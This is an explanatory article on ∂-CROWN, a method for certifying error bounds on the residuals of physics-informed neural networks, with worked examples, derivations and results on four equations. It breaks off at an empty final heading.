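# Certified error bounds for physics-informed neural networks: the ∂-CROWN work of Eiras, Kumar and co-authors

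## What the paper certifies and why testing sample points is not enough

∂-CROWN is a method for checking neural networks that solve differential equations. It computes an upper limit on how badly a given network violates its equation at any point in the region of space and time that the network covers. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues introduced it in *Provably Correct Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023), extending tools that other researchers had built to verify image classifiers.

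### Equations, networks and residuals

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates an unknown function of several variables, such as time and position, to its rates of change. PDEs describe many processes in physics and engineering, such as heat flow, air moving over a wing and pollutants seeping through soil. A PDE usually has many solutions. An initial condition fixes the state at the start, and boundary conditions fix what happens at the edges of the region. Together they narrow down the solutions, in well-behaved cases to a single one.

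Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow that also appears in acoustics and traffic studies, is the standard small example. Eiras and colleagues write it as

$$\partial_t u + u\,\partial_x u - \frac{0.01}{\pi}\,\partial_{x^2} u = 0, \qquad x \in [-1,1],\; t \in [0,1],$$

with the initial condition $u(0,x) = -\sin(\pi x)$ and the boundary conditions $u(t,-1) = u(t,1) = 0$. The first term is the rate at which the velocity $u$ changes at a fixed place. The second describes the fluid carrying its own velocity along, and the third is a weak viscosity that smooths out differences. Because the viscosity is so weak, the smooth starting wave steepens into a very sharp layer around $t = 0.4$, and a conventional solver needs a fine grid to follow it.

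Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, proposed solving such problems with what they called a physics-informed neural network (PINN). The network takes $t$ and $x$ as inputs and returns an estimate $u_\theta(t,x)$ of the solution, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The network is a smooth formula, so software can differentiate it exactly and put the derivatives into the left-hand side of the PDE. What is left over is the residual:

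$$f_\theta = \partial_t u_\theta + u_\theta\,\partial_x u_\theta - \frac{0.01}{\pi}\,\partial_{x^2} u_\theta .$$

For an exact solution the residual is zero everywhere. Training adjusts the weights to push it towards zero at chosen points, and to match the initial and boundary conditions at others. Eiras (2024), in the conference talk *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, writes the training loss as three sums:

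$$L = \sum_{x \in P_0} |u(0,x) - u_\theta(0,x)|^2 + \sum_{(t,x) \in P_b} |u(t,x) - u_\theta(t,x)|^2 + \sum_{(t,x) \in P_f} |f_\theta(t,x)|^2 .$$

The set $P_0$ contains points at the initial time, $P_b$ points on the boundary, and $P_f$ points in the interior, called collocation points. The first two sums use values of the true solution, which the initial and boundary conditions supply. The third uses only the equation, so training a PINN requires no solved examples. For Burgers' equation, Raissi and colleagues trained a network with 3,021 weights on 100 initial and boundary points and 10,000 collocation points. Training took about a minute on one graphics card, and the result had a relative error of 0.00067 against the exact solution.

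Two candidate functions show why the loss has three parts. The function $u = -\sin(\pi x)$, which keeps the starting wave unchanged at all times, meets the initial and boundary conditions exactly, but its residual is $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sin(2\pi x) - 0.01\pi\sin(\pi x)$, or about 1.55 at $x = 1/4$. The function $u = 0$ has zero residual and meets the boundary conditions, but it is wrong by as much as 1 at the start. This second function also shows that the residual differs from the solution error, $u_\theta - u$, which is usually what an engineer wants to know. Computing the residual at a point requires only the network and the equation, while computing the solution error requires the true solution, which is rarely available.

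This procedure does not guarantee a good result. Raissi and colleagues point out that no theory ensures that the optimiser finds the best weights, and in their experiments more collocation points did not always reduce the error. With 100 initial and boundary points, the relative error rose from 0.066 to 0.27 when they went from 2,000 to 4,000 collocation points, then fell again as they added more.

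### The case for speed

Eiras and colleagues argue that PINNs are attractive because they are fast, and they use the diffusion-sorption equation as an example. This PDE models a contaminant that spreads through groundwater while the soil binds part of it and slows it down. They write that a classical solver takes 59.83 seconds and a PINN takes 0.0027 seconds, more than 10,000 times faster.

Both timings come from *PDEBENCH* (Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that compares machine-learning methods with conventional solvers. Eiras and colleagues describe the 59.83 seconds as the time "per inference point", but in the benchmark it is the time for one entire simulation on a grid of 1,024 cells. The 0.0027 seconds is the time an already trained network takes to evaluate the last 20 time steps on the same grid. Training takes about another 165 seconds (15,000 passes at 0.011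 seconds each), so the solver is faster for someone who needs only one solution.

The network is worth training when a user queries the same solution many times, for instance inside a larger design calculation. A standard PINN solves only one instance of a problem, though, so a new initial condition requires retraining. *Learning a Neural Solver for Parametric PDE to Enhance Physics-Informed Methods* (2024) gives the time to train a separate PINN for every equation in one test set as 4,200 minutes, roughly three days.

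The two methods also differ in accuracy. Takamoto and colleagues measured a root-mean-square error of 0.099 for this PINN, on a concentration that runs from 0 to 1. In the same benchmark, a Fourier neural operator, a different kind of network that learns from solver output, had an error of 0.00059 and took 0.32 seconds, still far less than the solver. The PINN is fast, but its error is a good reason to check it.

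### A peak that ten thousand points missed

The usual check is to evaluate the trained network at a finite set of fresh points. For the groundwater network, Eiras and colleagues found a largest squared residual of 0.0011 over 10,000 random points from the domain, but 21.09 over 1,000,000 points. In absolute value, the largest residual rose from about 0.03 to about 4.6.

The largest residual among the sample points can't exceed the maximum over the whole domain, because the points are a subset of it, and it underestimates that maximum whenever the true peak lies between them. Narrower peaks are easier to miss. If the residual is large on one hundred-thousandth of the domain, 10,000 uniformly random points will miss that region about 90% of the time, while a million points will almost certainly hit it. After $N$ random points, we can say with 95% confidence that the residual exceeds the sampled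 maximum on less than about $3/N$ of the domain. For 10,000 points, that could be up to 0.03% of the domain, and the calculation doesn't bound the residual there.

In the groundwater problem, the initial and boundary conditions conflict at the corner where $t = 0$ and $x = 0$. The initial condition sets the concentration to 0 everywhere, while the boundary condition holds it at 1 at the left end, $x = 0$. Any smooth function that comes close to satisfying both must rise from 0 to 1 almost at once near that corner. Its derivatives there are very large, so the narrow peak that was missed is probably there too.

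A tester would have found no warning of this in the smaller sample. Of the four networks that Eiras and colleagues examined, this one had the second-lowest sampled maximum at 10,000 points and the highest at a million. These rankings don't measure quality, because residuals of different equations are on different scales, but only this network had such a jump. The same increase in sample size raised the maximum only from 10.74 to 10.76 for the network that solves the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how alloys separate into phases.

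The training loss is an even weaker guide because it averages over the training points. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on numerical methods, works through a small one-dimensional PINN whose loss settled at 0.00037, which corresponds to a typical residual of about 0.019 at the 50 training points. Bounds over the whole interval showed that the residual oscillates within about 0.03 across the interior and rises steeply at both ends. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) similarly concludes, by analysis, that making the residual small at selected points does not guarantee convergence over the full domain.

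### Definition 1

Eiras and colleagues respond by stating what a PINN has to satisfy at every point. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the spatial region, $\partial\mathcal{D}$ for its boundary, $[0,T]$ for the time interval and $\mathcal{C} = [0,T] \times \mathcal{D}$ for the whole domain. Their Definition 1 calls $u_\theta$ a $\delta_0, \delta_b, \varepsilon$-globally correct approximation of the exact solution if three conditions hold:

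1. $\displaystyle\max_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{D}} |u_\theta(0,\hat{x}) - u_0(\hat{x})|^2 \le \delta_0$
2. $\displaystyle\max_{t \in [0,T],\, \hat{x} \in \partial\mathcal{D}} |a\,u_\theta(t,\hat{x}) + b\,\partial_n u_\theta(t,\hat{x}) - u_b(t,\hat{x})|^2 \le \delta_b$
3. $\displaystyle\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} |f_\theta(x)|^2 \le \varepsilon$

Here $u_0$ is the required initial state. In the second condition, $a$ and $b$ are constants, $\partial_n$ is the rate of change perpendicular to the boundary, and $u_b$ is the required boundary value. This Robin condition can fix the function's value at the boundary, its slope there, or a combination of the two. Two of the paper's test problems instead require the solution to match at opposite ends of the region, so the authors bound the squared difference between its values there.

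All three tolerances limit squared quantities, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows a residual as large as 0.1. Each maximum is taken over a continuous set, so checking finitely many points cannot prove that a condition holds, although a single point where the tolerance is exceeded can disprove it.

Demanding this everywhere causes a problem at corners where the initial and boundary conditions disagree. In the groundwater problem, the initial condition requires a value of 0 at $t = 0$, $x = 0$, and the boundary condition requires 1. A continuous network has a single value $v$ there, so its squared errors are $v^2$ and $(1-v)^2$, and at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The paper's certified values for these two conditions, 0 and 0.00109, therefore cannot both hold at the corner, and anyone relying on them would need to know how much of the area around it the check left out.

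Eiras and colleagues compare the three numbers to the tolerance of a numerical solver. The comparison is useful in that a user chooses an acceptable level of violation in both cases, and the method has to stay below it. But a classical solver first replaces the PDE with a finite set of equations for values on a grid, and its tolerance limits only the error left in those equations. It doesn't limit the discretisation error, which is the difference between the grid equations and the PDE. That error can be large. When Takamoto and colleagues ran a solver for a two-dimensional reaction problem on a coarser grid, the result had a root-mean-square error of 0.18 against the fine-grid reference, about the same as their PINN's 0.19.

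The third condition applies the PDE itself to a function defined at every point, so $\varepsilon$ accounts for behavior between grid points, which a solver's tolerance does not. However, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) note in *Learn and Verify* that classical methods have established convergence guarantees, whereas neural approximations typically lack rigorous error bounds. Despite the word "correct" in its name, Definition 1 does not provide such bounds, because none of its three conditions limits the solution error in the interior.

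*TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof language Lean, includes a machine-checked theorem of the same form as the third condition. Under this theorem, a residual is certified to be at most $\varepsilon$ throughout a region if valid bounds on the network and its derivatives imply that limit. The example used is a Burgers-style PINN.

### Who did the work

Francisco Eiras, Adel Bibi and Philip Torr of the University of Oxford wrote the paper with Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and M. Pawan Kumar of Google DeepMind. They released it as a preprint in May 2023 and presented it that year at a workshop on formal verification at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where it was named an outstanding paper. The main conference published a revised version in 2024 as *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, with "correctness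 conditions" in the abstract changed to "error-based conditions".

The project continued Kumar, Torr and Bunel's research on proving properties of neural networks. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) opens with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and shows that several existing verifiers were forms of branch and bound. Such a verifier computes a cautious bound on the network's output over a region of inputs. If the bound is too loose to decide whether the property holds, the verifier splits the region and tries again on the parts. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021), which Kumar also co-wrote, tightened the bounds and reduced the computation needed. Splitting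 carried over to PINNs, but many of the other methods did not. The 2017 framework covers only piecewise linear networks and explicitly excludes the smooth tanh function that these PINNs use between their layers. It also bounds a network's output, whereas a residual is built from the output's derivatives.

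## How ∂-CROWN bounds the residual over one region

One run of ∂-CROWN takes a trained network and a box, which is a range for each input, such as $t \in [0.4, 0.5]$ and $x \in [0, 0.1]$. It returns a lower and an upper bound on the residual that hold at every point of the box. The residual's true range is usually narrower than these bounds, and the gap grows with the size of the box, so a full certificate combines runs on many small boxes.

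### Straight lines instead of ranges

For example, the single-neuron network $u(x) = \tanh x$ can serve as an approximate solution of $u' = 1 - u$ with $u(0) = 0$ on the interval $[0, 0.5]$. The derivative of $\tanh x$ is $1 - \tanh^2 x$, so the residual $u' + u - 1$ equals $\tanh x - \tanh^2 x$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.249 at $x = 0.5$. The residual of a large network can't be simplified this way, so a verifier has to bound $u$ and $u'$ separately and then add the bounds.

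The simplest way to do that is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a range for each quantity. Here $u$ lies in $[0, 0.462]$ and $u'$ in $[0.786, 1]$, so the residual lies in $[-0.214, 0.462]$. The upper bound is almost twice the true maximum because it adds the largest $u$, which occurs at $x = 0.5$, to the largest $u'$, which occurs at $x = 0$.

Linear relaxation keeps track of $x$. It replaces each curve with one straight line above it and one below. Both curves are concave here (they bend downwards), so a chord joining the end points stays below the curve and any tangent stays above it. With tangents at the midpoint, $x = 0.25$, the lines are

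$$0.924x \le u \le 0.010 + 0.940x, \qquad 1 - 0.427x \le u' \le 1.055 - 0.460x .$$

Adding the linear bounds on $u'$ and $u$ and subtracting 1 gives $0.497x \le u' + u - 1 \le 0.065 + 0.480x$, so the residual lies in $[0, 0.305]$. The falling line for $u'$ now offsets part of the rising line for $u$.

| Method on $[0, 0.5]$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 0.249 |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.214 | 0.462 |
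| Interval arithmetic on two halves | −0.060 | 0.402 |
| Lines, midpoint tangents | 0 | 0.305 |
| Lines, midpoint tangents, on two halves | 0 | 0.261 |
| Lines, tangents at $x = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.249 |

Halving the interval cuts the excess of the linear upper bound from 0.056 to 0.012. This is a little more than a factor of four, because the gap between a smooth curve and its tangent shrinks with the square of the width. The same split improves the interval arithmetic bound much less. The choice of tangent also matters. In the last row, moving both tangents to the right-hand end makes the bound exact.

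### CROWN: bounds on every neuron

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, carried this idea through networks with many layers. They wanted to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer, and their method, CROWN, handles tanh as well as piecewise linear functions. In the notation of ∂-CROWN, a network with $L$ layers computes

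$$y^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \sigma(y^{(k)}), \qquad z^{(0)} = x,$$

and its output is $u_\theta = y^{(L)}$. The matrix $W^{(k)}$ and vector $b^{(k)}$ hold the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is the activation, here tanh. The entries of $y^{(k)}$ are called pre-activations, because they are what the neurons receive before applying $\sigma$.

Suppose CROWN already has a numerical range for every pre-activation up to layer $k-1$. It then draws an upper and a lower line for each tanh over its range. To bound a pre-activation in layer $k$ from above, it writes that quantity as a weighted sum of the outputs $z^{(k-1)}$ and inserts the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of the $y^{(k-1)}$, which CROWN expands in the same way, layer by layer, until only the input remains:

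$$A^{(k),L} x + a^{(k),L} \;\le\; y^{(k)} \;\le\; A^{(k),U} x + a^{(k),U} .$$

A linear function on a box is easy to maximise, since each input can go to whichever end of its range helps. For $v^\top x + c$ on the box $x^L \le x \le x^U$,

$$\max = (v^+)^\top x^U + (v^-)^\top x^L + c,$$

where $v^+$ keeps the positive entries of $v$ and $v^-$ the negative ones. This gives the numerical range of $y^{(k)}$, which CROWN needs for the lines in the next layer. It therefore works forwards through the layers, and at each one substitutes all the way back to the input.

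Tanh is convex (it bends upwards) below zero and concave above. When the input range lies on one side of zero, a chord and a tangent are enough to bound the curve, as in the example. When the range includes both negative and positive values, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end and is tangent at a point left of zero. A binary search finds each tangent point. If the point falls outside the range, a chord between the two ends of the curve replaces that line.

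Within a convex or concave stretch, every tangent gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best one. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a fast gradient-based procedure for tightening such bounds, and the version of CROWN that uses it is called α-CROWN. The search can stop at any time and the bound will still hold. In the one-neuron example, it could lower the upper bound from 0.305 to 0.249 without any splitting, though the search takes time.

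CROWN alone can certify an initial condition, or a boundary condition that fixes the network's value, but not the residual, which depends on the network's derivatives. Eiras adds in his conference talk that the bounds may also be too loose to be informative. A loose bound can still be enough to certify a classifier, which only requires showing that one score stays above another, but a residual certificate reports the bound itself.

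### Derivatives as extra layers

Eiras and colleagues handle the derivatives by writing each one as a recursion that runs through the same layers. Their Lemma 1 is the chain rule. For the derivative with respect to input $x_i$,

$$\partial_{x_i} z^{(k)} = \sigma'(y^{(k)}) \odot \big(W^{(k)} \partial_{x_i} z^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad \partial_{x_i} z^{(0)} = e_i,$$

and $\partial_{x_i} u_\theta = W^{(L)} \partial_{x_i} z^{(L-1)}$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Differentiating again gives Lemma 2:

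$$\partial_{x_i^2} z^{(k)} = \sigma''(y^{(k)}) \odot \big(W^{(k)} \partial_{x_i} z^{(k-1)}\big)^2 + \sigma'(y^{(k)}) \odot \big(W^{(k)} \partial_{x_i^2} z^{(k-1)}\big),$$

starting from $\partial_{x_i^2} z^{(0)} = 0$, with the square also taken entry by entry.

These formulas are exact, but CROWN's rules do not cover the curves $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$, which need their own bounding lines, or products of two quantities that both vary with $x$. An ordinary network layer, by contrast, multiplies each neuron's output by a fixed weight.

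### Lines for σ′ and σ″

For tanh, $\sigma'(y) = 1 - \tanh^2 y$ is bell-shaped, with a peak of 1 at $y = 0$. It is concave between $y = -0.658$ and $y = 0.658$ and convex on both sides, so the two ends of a range of $y$ can fall in these three regions in six ways. The second derivative, $\sigma''(y) = -2\tanh y\,(1 - \tanh^2 y)$, has a maximum of 0.770 at $y = -0.658$ and a minimum of −0.770 at $y = 0.658$. Its curvature changes sign at −1.146, 0 and 1.146, which gives four regions and ten placements.

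Most placements reduce to the rules for tanh. If both ends of the range lie in one region, a chord and a tangent bound the curve. If they lie in neighbouring regions, the rules for tanh on a range straddling zero apply. A range that covers the whole bell, from one convex tail to the other, needs a new rule. There are two natural upper lines in this case. One starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to the left side of the bell, and the other does the same from the right. Any weighted average of two valid upper lines is also valid, so Eiras and colleagues use an average. Their lower line starts at whichever end of the range is closer to zero, where the curve is higher, and is tangent to the opposite tail. For $\sigma''$, the widest ranges need averages for both the upper and lower lines.

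Replacing these lines with constants wherever a range crosses regions made the certified squared residual for Burgers' equation about 33 times larger after the same computing time.

Deriving the lines from the curvature is safer than copying them from the paper, which contains errors. Its table for $\sigma'$ gives some slopes with $\sigma$ where $\sigma'$ belongs and $\sigma'$ where $\sigma''$ belongs. Its appendix also describes the initial condition of the Burgers' problem, $-\sin(\pi x)$, as convex for $x \le 0$ and concave for $x \ge 0$. The reverse is true, and lines drawn from that description would cut through the curve, making the bound invalid.

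### McCormick envelopes for products

Let $p$ lie in $[p_L, p_U]$ and $q$ in $[q_L, q_U]$. The product $(p - p_L)(q - q_L)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives a linear lower bound on $pq$. The other three pairs of end points work the same way, and together they form the McCormick envelope:

$$pq \ge p_L q + q_L p - p_L q_L, \qquad pq \ge p_U q + q_U p - p_U q_U,$$
$$pq \le p_U q + q_L p - p_U q_L, \qquad pq \le p_L q + q_U p - p_L q_U .$$

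The gap between $pq$ and any one of these bounds is at most the product of the two widths, $(p_U - p_L)(q_U - q_L)$. Halving both widths therefore cuts this limit to a quarter.

The product in Burgers' equation is $u\,\partial_x u$. For the one-neuron network on $[0, 0.5]$ it really lies in $[0, 0.363]$, and interval arithmetic gives $[0, 0.462]$. With $p = u$ and $q = u'$, the first of the two upper inequalities becomes

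$$u\,u' \le 0.462\,u' + 0.786\,u - 0.363,$$

and inserting the upper lines for $u$ and $u'$ gives at most 0.395. The second upper inequality reads $u\,u' \le u$ in this case and gives 0.480, which is worse than interval arithmetic.

The choice of inequality therefore matters. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, use a fixed pair, one lower and one upper, to bound products inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Eiras and colleagues allow any weighted average of the two upper inequalities and any weighted average of the two lower ones. A user can fix the weights in advance or optimise them as in α-CROWN.

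Even with well-chosen weights, the bound can remain loose because the envelope does not account for any connection between $p$ and $q$. For example, if the squared quantity in Lemma 2, $W^{(k)}\partial_{x_i} z^{(k-1)}$, ranges over $[-1, 1]$ for some neuron, its square cannot be negative, but a bound that treats the two factors as unrelated has to allow −1.

### Reusing the stored bounds

The main design choice is how to combine these pieces. At layer $k$, the relaxation bounds $\sigma'(y^{(k)})$ by lines in $y^{(k)}$, which depends on all the earlier layers. One option is to substitute backwards through those layers until only $x$ is left. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) takes a similar approach, generalising CROWN to any computation that software can write as a graph of simple operations, including the recursions of Lemmas 1 and 2.

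To shorten the computation, Eiras and colleagues directly substitute the linear functions of $x$ that CROWN has already stored as upper and lower bounds on each $y^{(k)}$, a step they call forward substitution. This gives $\sigma'(y^{(k)})$ linear bounds in $x$ and a numerical range over the box. The McCormick envelope then bounds its product with $\partial_{x_i} z^{(k-1)}$ by linear expressions in $x$ and $\partial_{x_i} z^{(k-1)}$. Only the derivative term still needs backward substitution, which ends at the first layer, where $\partial_{x_i} z^{(0)}$ is a known constant.

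Their Theorem 1 states that two linear functions of $x$, with closed-form coefficients, bound $\partial_{x_i} u_\theta$ from below and above throughout the box. Theorem 2 states the same for $\partial_{x_i^2} u_\theta$. Its proof reuses even more earlier bounds, because those on $\sigma'(y^{(k)})$ and on the first derivatives at every layer have already been computed, and only the factor with $\sigma''$ needs new bounds.

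Eiras et al. say the recursion takes $O(L)$ steps, against $O(L^2)$ for full back-propagation. The recursion takes one backward step per layer, while full back-propagation traces every layer's pre-activations back to the input separately, which takes $1 + 2 + \dots + L$ steps. With eight layers, that is 8 steps against 36. A program that adds up all the coefficients on a layer before moving down would avoid much of the repetition, so measured times are better evidence for the saving than the exponents. In their test on Burgers' equation, ∂-CROWN processed about seven times as many boxes as full back-propagation in the same time.

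Shi and colleagues introduced the idea of mixing forward and backward passes. They worked with networks in which every position in a text depends on every other. Using a forward pass through the parts that create this dependence reduced the computation for the backward pass by a factor of the text's length, and the bounds stayed comparably tight.

Forward substitution loses some accuracy. Suppose one term contributes $3y$ to an upper bound and another contributes $-3y$, for the same pre-activation $y$. Full back-substitution can add the two terms before replacing $y$ and get zero. Forward substitution replaces $y$ with its stored upper line in the first term and its stored lower line in the second, which leaves three times the gap between the lines. The certificate is still valid, but looser than necessary on that box.

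### From the derivatives to the residual

For Burgers' equation, the first upper McCormick inequality gives

$$f_\theta \;\le\; \partial_t u_\theta + p_U\,\partial_x u_\theta + q_L\,u_\theta - p_U q_L - \frac{0.01}{\pi}\,\partial_{x^2} u_\theta,$$

where $p_U$ is the upper end of the range of $u_\theta$ on the box and $q_L$ the lower end of the range of $\partial_x u_\theta$. Next, ∂-CROWN replaces $u_\theta$ and its derivatives with their linear bounds, choosing by sign as before. The second derivative has a negative coefficient, for instance, so an upper bound on the residual uses the *lower* bound on $\partial_{x^2} u_\theta$. What remains is one linear function of $t$ and $x$, and the formula for a box gives its maximum. The same procedure with the signs reversed gives the minimum.

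Definition 1 limits the squared residual, so the last step squares whichever of the two bounds is larger in absolute value. In the one-neuron example, the range $[0, 0.305]$ gives a certified $\varepsilon = 0.093$ on that interval, while the true value is 0.062. Other equations can require more work at this stage. The Allen–Cahn equation contains $u^3$, which is handled as nested products, and the groundwater equation contains a fractional power of $u$, which needs its own bounding lines.

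Eiras and colleagues give the total running time for one box as $O(R L^2 d^2)$, where $d$ is the number of neurons per layer and $R$ is the number of partial derivatives in the residual, which is 3 for Burgers' equation. The factor $L^2$ returns despite the shortcut because the envelopes require a numerical range at every layer, so the backward recursion must restart from each one. The factor $d^2$ comes from multiplying one row of coefficients by a weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's own running time as $O(m^2 n^3)$ for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons with $n$ outputs, because every neuron in a layer needs its own row. On that count, the ∂-CROWN figure should have $d^3$ as well. The difference hardly matters for comparing methods on the same network, but someone who plans to certify a wider network should expect the running time to grow with the cube of the width.

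### Which networks and equations the method covers

The theorems apply to fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the output of the whole previous layer. The activation must have first and second derivatives that straight lines can enclose, and the paper derives these lines only for tanh. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic, so a program must round its bounds outwards to give a strict proof.

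Eiras and colleagues derive bounds for first derivatives and for second derivatives with respect to a single input. They call the extension to cross-derivatives such as $\partial_x \partial_t u$ trivial but do not carry it out. This is plausible because the product rule gives the same kinds of terms as in Lemma 2. Third-order equations would need bounding lines for $\sigma'''$ and longer products. They describe the theory for this extension as relatively straightforward but expect looser bounds, because each further derivative adds to the chain of relaxations.

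Later work has overcome some of these limits with other methods. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, bound derivatives of tanh networks with any number of layers to compute guaranteed integrals of the squared residual for the heat and wave equations. Their more accurate integration rule requires second derivatives of the residual, and therefore network derivatives up to fourth order, including mixed ones. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) certifies residuals of Fourier neural operators with tanh activations, one input function at a time, and encloses the maximum residual in intervals about 0.001 wide. *TorchLean* covers small networks and derivatives up to second order. It encloses each derivative in an interval rather than between linear functions, which is simpler to formalise but generally looser on a box of the same size.

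## Splitting the domain: certified bounds and running times in the four tests

One run of ∂-CROWN over the whole domain would give a valid bound, but one too loose to be useful. Over the full range of $t$ and $x$, the inputs to many neurons cover most of the tanh curve, and no straight line stays close to all of it. Each further layer adds its own gap between line and curve, and the products in the derivative formulas magnify these gaps.

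In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks Approximating Differential Equations* (2024), Ellinas, Nellikath and colleagues trained their own network for Burgers' equation and bounded its residual with αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines CROWN with branch and bound. After five hours of splitting the ranges of individual neurons, with the domain left whole, the bound was 3.8 billion. Splitting the domain instead gave a bound of 44.7. The largest residual at their sample points was 1.0.

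### Greedy input branching

Eiras and colleagues also split the domain, and they use the bounds themselves to decide where to put the small boxes. Their Algorithm 1, greedy input branching, has five steps:

1. Evaluate the residual at random points of the domain and record the smallest and largest values.
2. Run ∂-CROWN on the whole domain, and store this box in a list with its lower and upper bounds.
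3. Take out the box with the largest gap, which is the distance from its upper bound to the sampled maximum or from its lower bound to the sampled minimum, whichever is greater.
4. Split that box into equal parts (four if the inputs are $t$ and $x$), run ∂-CROWN on each part and add the parts to the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget of splits runs out, then return the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound in the list.

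The one-neuron network $u(x) = \tanh x$ is a small example. It has one input, so each split produces two parts. On $[0, 0.5]$, the residual has a true maximum of 0.249, and midpoint tangents give an upper bound of 0.305. The first split gives bounds of 0.201 on the left half and 0.261 on the right. The left half cannot contain the maximum, so the algorithm splits the right half. This gives bounds of 0.233 and 0.251, so the certified bound for the whole interval is 0.251 after two splits.

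The result is valid whichever points are sampled, because the boxes in the list always cover the domain and the bounds of each box hold at all of its points. The samples also have little influence on the order of the splits. The algorithm compares every box with the same two sampled values, and subtracting the same number from every upper bound doesn't change their ranking, so the samples only affect how many splits go to tightening the upper bound and how many to the lower. Someone who wants a certificate for the squared residual could skip the sampling and always split the box with the largest bound in absolute value.

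Shrinking a box can loosen the bounds for some choices of lines, although Eiras and colleagues state that ∂-CROWN's bounds are guaranteed to tighten as the boxes shrink. With midpoint tangents, the upper bound on $\tanh x - 0.42x$ is 0.342 on $[0, 2]$ but 0.435 on $[0, 1]$, because the tangent for $[0, 2]$ happens to touch the $\tanh$ curve where this difference peaks. A program can avoid this by keeping the parent box's bound whenever the bound on a part is looser, since a bound that holds on a box also holds on every part of it.

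### The four networks

All four test networks use tanh and take $t$ and $x$ as inputs. The first solves Burgers' equation. The second solves a Schrödinger equation from quantum mechanics,

$$i\,\partial_t u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\partial_{x^2} u + |u|^2 u = 0, \qquad x \in [-5,5],\; t \in [0, \pi/2],$$

whose solution is complex, so the network has one output for the real part and one for the imaginary part. The third solves the Allen–Cahn equation,

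$$\partial_t u + 5u(u^2 - 1) - 10^{-4}\,\partial_{x^2} u = 0, \qquad x \in [-1,1],\; t \in [0,1].$$

The fourth is the groundwater network, which Eiras and colleagues took already trained from the PDEBench benchmark. It solves the diffusion-sorption equation,

$$\partial_t u - \frac{5 \times 10^{-4}}{R(u)}\,\partial_{x^2} u = 0, \qquad x \in [0,1],\; t \in [0,500],$$

where $u$ is the concentration of the contaminant. The factor $R(u)$ accounts for the binding by the soil, and with the paper's constants it is about $1 + 2.16\,u^{-0.126}$.

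Each residual certificate used 2 million splits. The sampled maxima come from a million random points.

| Equation | Hidden layers × neurons | Squared residual: sampled / certified | Residual: sampled / certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.018 / 0.103 | 0.134 / 0.321 | 2.8×10⁵ s (3 days) |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.000767 / 0.00555 | 0.028 / 0.074 | 1.2×10⁶ s (14 days) |
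| Allen–Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.76 / 10.84 | 3.280 / 3.292 | 6.7×10⁵ s (8 days) |
| Diffusion-sorption | 7 × 40 | 21.09 / 21.34 | 4.592 / 4.620 | 2.4×10⁶ s (28 days) |

The initial and boundary conditions were much faster to certify, because each concerns only one or two edges of the domain. With 5,000 splits each, most runs took less than four minutes and the slowest took 40 minutes. The largest certified bound on the squared error was 0.00161, for the Allen–Cahn initial condition, which corresponds to an error of at most about 0.04.

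For the groundwater test, the paper's results table gives the boundary value at $x = 0$ as 1, while the text gives it as 0. Only 1 makes sense, since with 0 no contaminant would ever enter. The certified error in the initial condition is exactly 0, after only 0.2 seconds of computation. An ordinary tanh network almost never equals zero along a whole edge, so there is probably an extra step after the seven layers that Eiras and colleagues list, such as replacing negative outputs with zero. This clipping would keep the fractional power of $u$ defined, but it would also put a kink in the network's output, which the bounds on its derivatives would have to cover. It would not remove the conflict between the initial and boundary conditions at the corner.

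### How tight the bounds are

Eiras and colleagues describe their bounds as tight. For Allen–Cahn and diffusion-sorption, the certified bound on the squared residual is within about 1% of the sampled maximum. It is 5.7 times the sampled maximum for Burgers and 7.2 times for Schrödinger.

Most of this contrast comes from differences in the peak residuals. The certified residual exceeds the sampled one by 0.187 for Burgers, 0.047 for Schrödinger, 0.012 for Allen–Cahn and 0.027 for diffusion-sorption. An excess of 0.047 is larger than the sampled maximum for Schrödinger, but it would be less than 2% of the maximum for Allen–Cahn. Some of the gap may come from the sampling. For Burgers, the sampled squared maximum rose from 0.0123 to 0.018 when the sample grew from 10,000 to a million points, and the true maximum could be higher.

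The two closest certificates are also the least useful for accepting a network. In the Allen–Cahn equation, the reaction term $5u(u^2-1)$ is at most about 1.92 in absolute value while $u$ stays between −1 and 1, so a residual of 3.28 is a gross violation. Sampling had already found this violation, and eight more days of computing showed only that the residual never exceeds 3.29. A certificate is most useful when the sampled residual is small and the user needs to rule out a hidden peak, as with the Burgers and Schrödinger networks. Their certificates rule out a peak like the one in the groundwater network, but they leave the true maximum uncertain by a factor of more than two.

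### What a certificate costs

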